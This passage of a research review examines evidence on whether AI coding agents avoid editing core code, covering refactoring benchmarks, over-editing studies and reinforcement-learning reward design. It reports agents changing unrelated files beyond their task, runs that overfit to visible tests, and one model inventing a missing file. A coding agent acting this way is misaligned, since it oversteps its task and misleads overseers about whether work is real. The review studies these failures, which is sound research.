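*RefactorPlatform* (2026) reports a similar failure in an audit of 414 failed runs on Python and Java projects. In 50.9% of the failures on tasks from RefactorBench, an older set of Python refactorings, the model made the local change correctly but did not update the code that depended on it.

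Agents also leave old code behind in this kind of work. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) set 70 refactoring tasks, which can involve moving duplicated logic into a shared module and removing the copies. Each of eight models would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks if only tests had counted. When a language model also checked each patch against a list of requirements written by experts, pass rates fell by about 15 to 40 percentage points, largely because the models had left the restructuring half done. The best system, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, met all the mandatory requirements 48.6% of the time.

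### Main logic first

Rewriting an old program in a new language can produce the same kind of gap. Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, had Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 translate 12 features of a shopping-mall management system from Visual Basic 6 to C#. The agent had one session per feature, with no human feedback. Alves, who maintains the old system, had listed 331 business rules and database operations that the new version needed to reproduce, and the agent failed on 100 of them:

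| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missing adjacent module, such as data import, reports or e-mail notifications | 42 |
| Missing database operation | 22 |
| Missing rule | 20 |
| Missing connection to another module | 10 |
| Present but wrong | 6 |

The agent reproduced 92% of the rules and operations in the simplest features and 47% in the two most complex ones. In one of the complex features, the old program saved a purchase request, e-mailed the people who had to approve it, and kept it pending until they did. The new program saved the request but did not send the e-mail.

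Alves and colleagues conclude that the agent prioritised each feature's core, by which they mean its main logic. Both modules they migrated are optional additions to the company's core system, and the agent was writing new code that nothing depended on yet. The study is therefore better evidence that agents neglect what surrounds a central piece of code than that they are willing to edit heavily used core code.

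Some of the missing rules may have been hard to find. The agent reproduced 67% of the six rules in a small feature for managing brands, compared with 92% of the 12 rules for negotiating proposals. The negotiation rules were together in well-organised files, while one brand rule that the agent missed was in the code for an on-screen form, away from the main logic.

Agents also struggle to add features that span many files. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 combinations of agent and model on 50 features for the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. The best combinations completed 12% of the tasks. The success rate was 18% on tasks that required changes to one or two files and 2% on tasks that required changes to seven or more. In 11% to 15% of cases, agents changed some of the required files but missed others, and in 4% to 7% they left a multi-file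 change incomplete.

This is weak evidence about core code, because a larger task has more places to go wrong and the results don't show how central the missed files were. The most common problem, found in 54% of failures, was a missing feature flag, a switch that lets the company turn on a new feature for some users first. Another 22% of failures involved missing data models, the structures that hold an app's information. Many parts of an app may share a data model, so in some of these cases the agent could have been avoiding core code. The tests checked only the text of each patch, without running the app, so they may have rejected some working solutions.

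### Changing code that already works

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the developers' fix to each, and then gave agents the original bug report. The right response was to leave the program's code unchanged, though agents were free to add tests or documentation. They could find the fix in the project's history as the most recent commit. Depending on the model and framework, agents still changed the code in 35% to 65% of the tasks.

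Another model labelled what the Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent had done in each run. In 87.1% of the runs with unnecessary edits, the agent had changed code unrelated to the reported bug, and in 47.1% it had made a change with no effect (a run could have both labels). In about a quarter, the agent had explicitly recognised that the bug was already fixed and edited the code anyway. The labels are approximate, since only about 80% of the model's labels matched human ones in a check of 50 runs.

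How often GPT-5.4 mini made unnecessary edits depended heavily on the prompt. It made them in 39.5% of tasks when it received only the bug report, and in 63.5% when the prompt told it to edit the code. The rate fell to 11.5% when the prompt told it to reproduce the bug first and make no changes if the bug was gone. When the prompt asked it to reproduce the bug but didn't mention that it could leave the code unchanged, the rate was 52.5%. An agent whose main tendency was to protect existing code would not need to be told that it could leave the code unchanged.

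Newer models also keep editing if a user keeps asking. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 60 small Java programs that left little room for improvement. A simulated user asked for further refactoring ten times without saying what to change. The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. Before first stopping, they changed up to 31 times as many lines as the original program contained. Most of the measurable improvement in quality came from the first turn.

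In Jiang and colleagues' study, the agents showed little caution about changing code that already worked. They also kept editing in large projects such as the search engine Elasticsearch, where a single turn could change thousands of lines. However, the researchers deliberately designed a demanding user, and it isn't strange for an agent to comply with a repeated request.

### Edits that nobody requested

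*Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) opens with a pull request in which an agent that was supposed to remove three lines of unused code changed 16,881 lines in 89 files, but the paper's data show that agents usually restructure less than people do. The researchers examined 3,691 patches for 128 Java issues, none of which was mainly a request for refactoring. The patches came from three frameworks and 12 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025.

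| | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that include refactoring | 21.4% | 36.7% |
| Refactoring operations per patch | 0.66 | 1.75 |

In 25.5% of the comparisons, only the developers had restructured code, and in 10.7% only the agent had. Agents' restructuring also tended to be more local. They most often gave part of an expression its own name, while developers most often moved code into a separate method.

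One language model judged that 50% of the agents' patches with refactoring contained at least one unnecessary or unsafe operation, and another judged that 71% did. The patches they flagged are only about 11% to 15% of all the agents' patches. So unrequested restructuring is a problem, but it doesn't suggest that agents are more willing than developers to change a program's structure. If anything, it suggests they are less willing, which fits the smaller and more local pull requests described in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*.

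Agents sometimes make unrequested edits in narrow tasks. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,400 tasks from 115 projects, such as writing one function, moving or deleting a file, or running a function. The worst combination of framework and model changed unrelated files in 21.5% of the file-management tasks. When the task was only to run or test a function, the worst combination did so in 30% of cases. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 8% of the file-management tasks and 8.5% of the run-or-test tasks.

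The study's highest figure for unintended edits, 59.3% in code-writing tasks, counts changes to a function's docstring, the written description at its start, so it is less alarming than it looks. These edits counted as unintended because the agent was supposed to write the rest of the function. Agents rarely changed a function's signature, which specifies its name and inputs. But when they moved a function to another file, they sometimes missed files that referred to it, much as they missed callers in refactoring tasks.

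### Do these findings conflict with the earlier evidence?

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks give agents different information. The descriptions in SWE-Bench ProMax name the components to change, whereas an agent given a customer's complaint about an invoice has to work out that the fault is in the parser.

*CodeTaste* (2026) tests agents on large refactorings originally done by human developers. When the prompt specified the refactoring in detail, agents' changes matched the intended ones up to 70% of the time. When agents had to decide for themselves what to restructure, the best result was under 8%. Some of that drop may come from agents improving the code in ways the developers hadn't chosen. But an agent that can carry out a core change may also fail to see that one is needed.

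An agent can also change more code than necessary while avoiding the core. For example, it could rewrite 200 lines of the invoice file, swap the day and month in three places, and never open the parser. Gloaguen and colleagues found unnecessary edits, which would be evidence against core avoidance only if many were in core files. They did not measure how many were.

A single habit might explain much of the evidence. Agents may start with whatever the request points to and stop before they have followed the connections far enough. In a refactoring, they would start with the core file and miss some of its callers. With a bug report, they would start with the symptom and might miss its cause. No study has tested this explanation directly, but its predictions can be compared with those of a general reluctance to change core code:

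| Request | Prediction if agents are reluctant to change core code | Prediction if agents start from what the request points to | What studies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refactor a named core file | File unchanged or bypassed | File changed, some callers missed | Central files often changed, callers missed |
| Fix a bug that shows far from its cause | Workaround near the symptom | Workaround near the symptom | Some workarounds, but agents usually edit the right file |
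| Fix a bug that is already fixed | Few edits to core code | Edits near the code that the report describes | Many unnecessary edits, often unrelated to the bug |
| Take the next step in a project | Edits in peripheral code | Edits wherever the project marks unfinished work | Mostly marked gaps, in Lean projects |

The refactoring results favour the starting-point explanation over a general reluctance to change the core. They don't rule out a mild reluctance, because an agent told directly to change a file has little choice. Bug reports can't separate the two explanations when the symptom is in peripheral code. The 12 small tasks that no agent solved are also ambiguous, since agents edited the same file as the developers in ten of them. Agents' edits to unrelated code in already-fixed programs don't fit either explanation well.

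The experiment with two versions of the billing program could be a better test if half of the complaints named the invoice and half named the parser. Agents might repair the parser less often when 40 files depend on it. If this happened only when the complaint named the invoice, the problem would be finding the fault or recognising where the repair belongs. If it also happened when the complaint named the parser, reluctance to change widely used code would be a more plausible explanation.

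### What remains unexplained

Gloaguen and colleagues also tested agents on 150 tasks where the code contained an incorrect fix, written by the weaker model GPT-5 nano, so the agents did need to change something. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these tasks, compared with 65.0% when the fix was correct. GPT-5.4 mini left it unchanged in 77.3%, compared with 60.5%. The two sets of tasks were not identical, so the differences may not mean much, but the agents apparently left an incorrect fix alone at least as often as a correct one.

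Neither reluctance to change code nor eagerness to act explains both the unnecessary edits to correct code and the missing edits to faulty code. Perhaps agents take a recent patch as a sign that someone has dealt with the bug, and don't check it carefully enough. If so, a later agent that finds a day-and-month swap already in the invoice file might never look at the parser.

It's also unclear why agents restructure less than developers when they fix bugs. They may avoid changing code that other code depends on, training may have discouraged them from over-editing, or they may just be making the change requested in the bug report. To see whether the first explanation is likely, researchers could count the dependents of the code that developers restructured and agents left alone.

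## Does training favour edits outside the core?

When agents restructure less code than developers do, it may be because training has taught them which kinds of patch succeed. A language model first learns to predict text, including a lot of code. In post-training, it then learns from examples of good work and practises on tasks that a computer can score. If workarounds score better than repairs to core code, a model could learn to avoid the core without anyone intending it.

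### How a model practises on repositories

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. For coding agents, a task usually consists of a repository with a fault, a description of the problem and some hidden tests. With GRPO, a widely used method, one round of practice works roughly like this:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times, often eight or 16.
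2. A program applies each patch to a clean copy of the repository and runs the target tests and regression tests.
3. A patch that passes all of them earns 1. Any other patch earns 0.
4. The program compares each reward with the average for that task. It adjusts the model so that the steps in above-average attempts become more likely and the steps in below-average attempts become less likely.

If all the attempts pass or all of them fail, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the task.

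*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this all-or-nothing reward the standard recipe. Open training projects that use it include *SWE-Master* (2026), *Li²SAO* (2026) and *SWE-growth* (2026). *SWE-World* (2026) applies the same rule but has a language model predict the test results instead of running the tests. *ExecCritic* (2026) modifies the reward, giving a patch 1.5 if it passes at the first try, 1.0 if it passes after revision, and at most 0.2 if it fails the official tests. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes removing tasks whose tests don't match the task descriptions and monitoring agents for cheating. None of these rewards depends on how central the changed code is.

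### When a workaround earns more than a repair

Such a reward could still affect where agents work, because a change to a core module can break more things. Suppose an agent practises on faults like the one in the date parser. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration:

| | Core repair | Workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the target tests | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Dependents, each with a 1% chance of breaking | 40 | 2 |
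| Chance that nothing breaks | 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67 | 0.99² ≈ 0.98 |
| Chance of earning the reward | 0.9 × 0.67 ≈ 0.60 | 0.8 × 0.98 ≈ 0.78 |

The workaround earns the reward more often, even though the core repair is more likely to solve the problem. If the agent tried each approach four times, about 2.4 core repairs and 3.1 workarounds would pass on average. Over many rounds, training would shift the agent towards workarounds.

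Better target tests could reverse this. Suppose a share s of the tasks has a test that every workaround fails, such as a direct test of the parser. The workaround's average reward drops to (1 − s) × 0.784, while the core repair's stays at 0.602. The core repair therefore has the higher average reward when s is above 1 − 0.602/0.784, or about 23% of the tasks.

The result also depends on the other numbers. With 13 or fewer dependents, the core repair earns more than the workaround even if no test catches workarounds. With 40 dependents, the repair earns more if each dependent has less than about a 0.3% chance of breaking.

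The calculation also assumes that dependents break independently, but one mistake in the parser would probably break many modules at once. In the extreme case, all of a file's dependents break together or not at all. If the chance that they break is 1%, the core repair earns 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89 and the workaround earns 0.8 × 0.99 ≈ 0.79.

Another assumption is that the regression tests detect every breakage. If they detected fewer than about 31% of breakages, the core repair would earn more reward than the workaround, because the agent would rarely lose a reward for breaking something. Gaps in the regression tests therefore have the opposite effect to gaps in the target tests, which favour workarounds.

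Finally, what the agent learns has to carry over to other programs. For that, it would have to recognise something core modules have in common, such as being imported by many files. An agent that learns only to leave one date parser alone has not learned to avoid core code.

### What do the tests used in training catch?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, checked the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from real projects. On 512 tasks that remained after an audit for unfair tests, a small model wrote 1,854 different patches that passed. At least 26.1% of these patches broke existing behaviour that no test covered, and the researchers confirmed each case by running a counterexample. The true share of wrong patches could be much higher, since another 37.3% were undetermined and the method couldn't detect incomplete fixes. Regression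 tests in training are therefore far from complete, which weakens the argument that they discourage agents from editing core code.

Zhang and colleagues then turned counterexamples into new tests for 143 of the 512 tasks and trained a model with them. In the two training runs they could compare, the model passed the new tests only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than a model trained without them would have. The 143 tasks are 28% of the total, above the 23% threshold in the illustration, but the situations differ because the new tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches and checked for broken behaviour, not workarounds. Still, the result suggests that somewhat better tests may do little to change an agent's habits.

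Tests can also be too strict. Of the 2,001 tasks whose tests the researchers judged, 55% had a test that would reject some correct fixes. One task was to add a warning about an outdated way of using a function, and its test required the developers' exact wording. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning, but only the two with the developers' sentence passed. Tests like this can push agents towards the developers' solution even when other solutions are correct.

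Pass rates on SWE-bench Verified don't suggest that workarounds generally earn more reward. Among the patches that Ebrahimi and colleagues sorted, those that worked around the old logic or addressed the issue elsewhere passed less often than those that removed it. If practice tasks followed the same pattern, training would discourage both approaches. But workarounds may pass less often because agents resort to them on harder tasks, where any patch is less likely to pass. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so the fair comparison is between a workaround and a repair for the same bug.

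The Qwen team's data have a similar limit. The team's automated review found that 30% of training runs by one of its models overfitted to visible tests. Those runs passed the hidden tests 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs.

### Rewards based on partial success or resemblance

With an all-or-nothing reward, a patch that breaks one old test earns the same as a patch that does nothing. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the patch that breaks old tests can earn less. Suppose a task has two target tests and 38 regression tests. An agent that changes nothing passes 38 of the 40 and earns 0.95. An agent that repairs the parser might pass both target tests but fail three old tests that expect 3 May, so it passes 37 and earns 0.925.

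Xu and colleagues observed this effect when they trained a 30-billion-parameter model with such a reward. The average penalty for breaking old tests was 3.71 times the average reward for progress. Patches that didn't change the share of tests passed received 58.3% of the positive signals, and the model's performance soon collapsed. When the researchers grouped tests that behaved alike and gave more weight to those that fewer patches passed, the ratio fell to 1.08, and 81.6% of the positive signals went to patches that made progress.

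This is the clearest evidence that a reward can make a coding agent too cautious. But the caution applies to any change that might break a test, and the study doesn't report whether the model avoided core files in particular. The study also used the share of tests passed as the reward, which is not standard.

An earlier approach rewarded patches for resembling the developers' patch, not for passing tests. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used it because running the tests of so many real projects was expensive and often impossible. A patch in the wrong format scored −1, and any other patch scored between 0 and 1 depending on how similar its text was to the developers'. The trained model, based on Meta's Llama 3, solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a strong result for its size at the time.

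If the developers had repaired the date parser, this reward would give the swap in the invoice file a low score even if it passed every test, regardless of how many dependents the parser had. But the reward would also give a lower score to a correct repair that used different code from the developers'. If the developers had written a workaround, the model would learn to write one too.

Wei and colleagues also noticed how easily training data can affect where a model edits. In early experiments, they showed the model only the files that developers had changed, and it learned to edit every file it saw, so they had to add related files that needed no change.

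Training still relies on similarity and other substitutes for tests when tests can't run. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends test results as the main reward for program repair, and similarity for security repairs that researchers can't test. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another language model judges the patches because most of the tasks have no environment for running code. Instructing the judge to give workarounds lower scores would only help if it could detect them.

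### Small patches in the training tasks

Agents might also learn to make narrow changes because most of their practice tasks need only narrow changes. According to *Skywork-SWE* (2025), the reference patches in SWE-Gym Lite, a smaller version of SWE-Gym, change an average of 1.0 files. In the C and C++ tasks of *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026), the median fix changes one file and three lines, while the median training repository has 1,393 source files.

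But a one-file patch can still change core code, as the correct repair of the date parser does by changing a line or two. One-file tasks don't give an agent practice in changing how a core module is used, which also requires updating its callers. The shortage of multi-file tasks could therefore help explain why agents miss callers in refactoring tasks, but it is a weaker explanation for why an agent would patch the invoice file instead of the parser.

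Small patches are also normal in human work. *PR4Code* (2026) found that 75% of pull requests in Java projects and 70% in Python projects change only one or two files. Training on narrow tasks can still improve a model's performance on broader ones. Xu and colleagues trained a model mostly on single-file tasks, and its success rate on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which often involve several files, rose from 12.2% to 20.2%.

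Some newer projects include much broader changes. The median reference patch in *OriGent* (2026), a set of 18,257 hardware-engineering tasks, changes 133 lines across four files, and 89.1% of the patches change more than one file. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes training a model on 733,705 multi-file edits from real pull requests before post-training. If training on narrow edits causes models to make narrow edits, models trained on these broader changes should make fewer of them.

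Training could also contain too few useful examples of core changes because models trained with GRPO learn nothing from tasks that every attempt fails, and some recipes remove those tasks. Shayanfar and colleagues found that agents succeed somewhat less often on central code, so the failed tasks could include many of the core ones. However, in the sample of original SWE-Gym tasks that Zhang and colleagues used for training, 74% of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes, so removing never-solved tasks may mostly remove those with faulty tests.

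### A bias towards adding

Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that agents' habit of keeping old code may partly come from the text that models learn from. They cite Adams and colleagues (2021), who found that people tend to overlook changes that remove something, and Winter and colleagues (2023), who found a bias towards addition in the statistics of English text.

Language models can have the same bias. Santagata and De Nobili (2024), in *More is More*, gave models tasks such as improving a soup recipe, and most models preferred to add something in most of the tasks. The preference was weaker for recipes with more ingredients. When asked to improve a summary, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to shorten it. These models are now old, and improving a recipe is very different from editing code, so the study is only weak evidence about current coding agents.

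A bias towards adding code also wouldn't determine where an agent adds it. An agent with this bias could add a day_first setting to the date parser just as easily as a swap to the invoice file. The bias would favour edits outside the core only when the core repair is mainly a deletion and the agent adds code elsewhere instead.

### Teaching a model to delete

If models keep old code because their training included too few examples of removing it, more examples should help. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this by post-training two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. They used the same code examples for both, but added 12,821 examples of deletion to one, about 0.7% of its training text. Of these, 10,000 were deletions within a single file and 2,821 were across a repository.

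| | Without deletion examples | With deletion examples |
|---|---|---|
| CanItDelete tasks completed correctly | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Left code that it should have removed | 80.4% | 66.5% |
| Removed the code but made other wrong changes | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified tasks solved | 25.4% | 30.7% |

The model became more willing to delete code, but not much better at judging how much to delete. The share of tasks with leftover code fell by 13.9 percentage points, of which 7.2 points became correct deletions. In the other 6.7 points, the model removed everything it should have but also changed something else, usually by deleting too much.

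The improvement on SWE-bench Verified is interesting because most tasks there require some deletion. On two other editing benchmarks, which don't focus on deletion, one score rose by 1.4 points and the other fell by 0.2. But one version of the model had more training data than the other, including 2,821 repository tasks that another agent had completed. These resemble SWE-bench tasks. A fairer comparison would have given the other version 12,821 examples of ordinary edits. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and tried it on only one model.

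The experiment shows that training can reduce the habit, but it does not show that a lack of deletion examples caused it. The researchers also did not record whether the examples involved core or peripheral files.

### Training against over-editing

Other researchers have tried to train models to change less code. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, first trained models to repair single functions with a reward for correctness alone. The models solved more tasks, but they also rewrote more of each function. The researchers then added a penalty for large edits. It applied only to correct repairs, and only when enough of the model's attempts at the task were correct. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. An edit counts as small if it changes no more lines than the reference repair:

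| Training | Python: correct | Python: correct with a small edit | Verilog: correct | Verilog: correct with a small edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Penalty for large edits added | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

The middle row is the most relevant to what causes core avoidance. Edits grew, whereas we would expect them to shrink if rewarding correct code made models cautious in general. However, the functions stood alone, so the experiment leaves out the risk of breaking 40 other modules, which makes core repairs less rewarding in the illustration.

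Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, also found that the reward strongly affects the size of edits. They planted small faults in Python functions and measured how much code a model changed beyond what was necessary. In one case, GPT-5.4 added 60 lines when a one-line fix would have been enough. Of the repairs with the most unnecessary changes, 64.2% added checks or fallbacks that the task didn't need.

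The researchers then trained a model with 4 billion parameters. A repair that failed the tests earned −0.2. A repair that passed earned

reward = 0.1 − (share of code the model changed − share the reference repair changed)

A repair as small as the reference received a reward of 0.1. One that changed an extra 20% of the function received −0.1, and one that changed more than an extra 30% received less than a failed repair. On kinds of fault that the model hadn't been trained on, the average excess change was 0.050 with this reward and 0.189 with a reward for correctness alone. The share of correct repairs was also slightly higher with this reward, at 78.2% compared with 73.5%.

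Learning from examples worked less well than reinforcement learning. A model trained to copy minimal repairs fixed 93.2% of familiar kinds of fault but only 45.8% of unfamiliar ones. It also scored 14.9 points lower on a general programming test, while the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.6 points higher. The preference for small edits carried over to real Java bugs, where the average edit fell from 51.9 to 35.3 tokens, though the model fixed only about 7% of those bugs with or without the training.

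### Could rewarding small edits lead to more workarounds?

A penalty on large edits would probably help with the date parser, because the correct repair changes a line or two, while the swap in the invoice file takes a few. The penalty would also discourage the unneeded checks and fallbacks that make up much of over-editing, some of which are themselves workarounds.

The risk is in tasks where the core repair is large, because the formula above gives extra reward for changing less code than the developers did. Suppose the parser needs the country each date comes from, so all 40 callers have to change, but an agent could instead add a special case to the invoice file. If the core repair changes 30% of the code, as the developers' did, the special case changes 5%, and both pass the tests, the core repair gets 0.1 and the special case gets 0.1 − (0.05 − 0.30) = 0.35.

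This wasn't much of a problem in the original experiment, because the reference repair reversed the planted faults and a much smaller patch would rarely have worked. Zhu and colleagues also deliberately left out architectural changes, where a broad rewrite may be the right choice. Ke and colleagues' penalty has a similar weakness in larger tasks. It compares the sizes of correct attempts, so if a workaround and a core repair both pass, the shorter one gets a higher reward. Ke and colleagues left whole files and projects to future work.

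Nobody appears to have tested whether rewarding small edits makes models use more workarounds. Researchers could test this by giving a model tasks that call for changes to core code, before and after training it to make small edits. The core fix would be shorter than the workaround in some tasks and longer in others. If workarounds became more common only where the core fix was longer, the model would have learned to keep edits short rather than to avoid core code.

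### How much could training explain?

The case that training causes core avoidance currently rests more on arithmetic than on observation. Several experiments, most of them on small models, show that rewards and examples change how much code a model edits or deletes, but none varied how many other files depend on the faulty code. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish their rewards in enough detail to show whether the arithmetic applies to those models.

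The experiment with two versions of the billing program could be extended to training. Researchers would train two copies of one model on the same faults, with the same tests for the faulty module. In the first copy's training, 40 files would depend on that module, each with regression tests, while in the second copy's only one file would. Both copies would then try to fix faults in the core modules of new programs. If the first copy wrote more workarounds, that would be direct evidence that training with this reward can lead a model to avoid changing core code.

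An easier first step would be to give an open model the two-version test before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. If the model already repaired the parser less often in the core version before this training, the reward for passing tests couldn't be the original cause.

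## What else could keep agents out of core code?

An agent might leave the date parser alone and swap the day and month in the invoice file for reasons other than training rewards. It might be cautious about changes that could break something, know too little about the program, or assume existing code is correct. Or people might have told it, directly or indirectly, to work elsewhere. The patch would look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, a list of the parser's 40 dependents won't help an agent that has no permission to edit the parser.

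### Caution

Several reports of cautious agents come from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes Cursor's attempts to run hundreds of agents at once on a single project. At first, all the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, where each agent checked what the others were doing and claimed a task. A lock prevented two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it for too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents "avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes instead".

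Cursor next gave the agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and each worker completed its task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. With this arrangement, the agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Lin reports that the separate roles solved most of the coordination problems.

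Cursor's account describes its own system without a controlled comparison, and the company changed the agents' instructions during the project. The account is also about difficult tasks, which don't always involve core files. An obscure browser feature can be hard to implement even if nothing depends on it, while the date parser needs a change of only a line or two.

*Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin), a longer account, suggests a different reason for the small changes: the agents "avoided contention and conflict". When hundreds of agents share a repository, their edits may be most likely to collide in heavily used files, so an agent might work elsewhere just to get its changes accepted. That wouldn't explain why an agent working alone would avoid the parser. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Planners created only a few tasks when asked to "generate many tasks", but were much more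 ambitious when asked for 20 to 100.

In July 2026, Lin of Cursor wrote in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that agents have learned from working with humans in existing projects "not to touch core code even when it needs to change". This is the most explicit statement of core avoidance from any developer of coding agents in the literature covered here, but Lin gives no count, example or test of where the habit came from.

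Some of Cursor's other data seem to suggest the opposite. Cursor had its agents rebuild the database SQLite from its manual, in the programming language Rust. In one run of the old system, 1,173 agents touched the busiest file, and their edits conflicted 7,771 times. Lin doesn't report how many files depended on that file, so it may not have been a core module. But these agents did not avoid files that other agents relied on for their work.

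To address this, Cursor lets agents break code on purpose. An agent that thinks a core change is worthwhile can make a small patch outside its assigned area and leave a comment explaining why. Code that relies on the old design then fails to compile. Each agent that hits one of these errors finds the comment and updates its own part of the program.

This would work well if the date parser began to require a country for each date, because all 40 callers would fail to compile. It would not work if the parser started returning 5 March instead of 3 May, because every caller would still compile. A module that already swaps the day and month itself would then produce wrong dates without any error.

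The remedy's effect is also unknown. With one combination of models, the new system needed 9,908 lines of code to pass the whole test suite, compared with 64,305 for the old one. But Cursor had also changed how agents planned, resolved conflicts and reviewed each other's work, so the improvement could have come from any of these changes.

In *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a commentary on the July post, dsebastien describes agents as becoming "afraid to touch core code". Lin had written only that they learned not to, which describes their behaviour without giving a motive. We can call an agent risk-averse if it prefers a small change that will probably work to a more useful one that might fail. Researchers can test for this by varying how much a mistake would break, but the result wouldn't show that the model fears anything.

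### Missing facts

An agent may also choose the wrong place for a change because it doesn't know how the core file and its users fit together. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, study this kind of gap, which they call coherence debt:

coherence debt of an edit = number of facts the edit requires that are in neither the agent's recent context nor the model's memory from training

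Suppose an agent needs to know three facts to repair the date parser safely: the company writes the day first, the payment-reminder module already swaps day and month, and an old test expects 3 May. If the agent learns the first fact from the customer's complaint but hasn't read the module or the test, it is missing two facts, so the repair has a coherence debt of two. The workaround in the invoice file requires only the first fact, so its debt is zero. Core changes will often have more debt than peripheral ones, because each piece of code that depends on the core can add a fact the agent needs to know.

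To measure what missing facts cost, Mohammadi and colleagues built tasks with eight independent parts. Each part involved three files that had to agree on a value stored in a separate file, and four tests checked it. They then removed some of the values:

| Values removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed (median, out of 32) | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

When a value was missing, exactly the four tests that depended on it failed. The distance between a fact and the edit made no visible difference. When the researchers supplied a fact, agents used it just as reliably with 128,000 characters of other text in between.

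But missing facts rarely stopped agents from editing. When all eight values were removed, Claude Opus reported in all eight runs that it could not proceed. Claude Sonnet did so in two of eight, and GPT-5 in none. Claude Haiku made up the missing file in three of its eight runs. This counts against the idea that agents avoid core code because they don't understand it. An agent that knows the parser is at fault, but not how other modules use it, would probably repair it and break something. Missing facts explain the workaround better when the agent doesn't know that the parser is at fault. An agent that leaves the parser alone because it notices how little it knows is showing a form of caution.

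The results from ordinary repositories are less clear. As a rough measure, Mohammadi and colleagues calculated how many of an edited file's directly connected files the agent had read shortly before the edit. In 122 runs on SWE-bench Verified, this measure predicted success no better than chance. The models' training data may have already covered these projects, or the connections between files may be a poor guide to which facts matter.

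*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand how existing programs are organised. The researchers collected 500 questions that developers had asked about 50 projects, such as why a component behaves as it does. They gave the questions to 20 models working in Claude Code and scored the answers against checklists of facts drawn from answers the developers had accepted. GPT-5.2 had the best score, 62.7%, and its successor GPT-5.4 scored 60.4%.

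The researchers also had another model sort the low-scoring answers from three of the models by what had gone wrong:

| Problem | Average share of low-scoring answers |
|---|---|
| Found the relevant code but misinterpreted it | 32.7% |
| Gave a vague or incomplete explanation | 28.2% |
| Didn't find the relevant files | 18.9% |
| Proposed edits instead of explaining the program | 15.8% |
| Referred to things that don't exist | 3.7% |

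Agents misread the right code more often than they failed to find it, much as Kim and colleagues found for failed patches. Yang and colleagues call the fourth problem "edit bias". Its share ranged from 10.4% for GPT-5.2 to 24.0% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Their two main examples of edit bias differ in what the model proposed to change. In one, the model proposed rewriting core logic when the user needed only a change of settings. In the other, a user of adk-python, a toolkit for building AI agents, asked whether it was possible to add a setting for where the program saves its logs. The program was crashing on Windows because it lacked permission to create a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut to another file. GPT-5.2 explained how to add the setting, which would not have stopped the crash. The maintainer's solution was to copy the file instead of linking to it.

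GPT-5.2's answer resembles a workaround, though the user asked for a setting. The first example is the opposite of core avoidance. If poor understanding were the main problem, we would expect agents to make unnecessary core changes as well as miss necessary ones, whereas caution would mainly produce missed changes. *RepoProbe* tests how agents answer questions, not how they edit code, so it can't show how often either mistake occurs in patches.

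### Deference to existing code

Some programmers complain that agents treat whatever they find in a repository as intentional. In *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, subjunct describes agents that add a fallback to preserve a feature that the user wrote yesterday and now wants to replace. The title refers to Chesterton's fence, the principle that people shouldn't remove something until they know why it is there. The principle is good advice for someone who can find out why, but an agent that starts each session without memories often can't. The complaint is an anecdote, but it fits the patches in which Ebrahimi and colleagues found old logic with a new condition around it.

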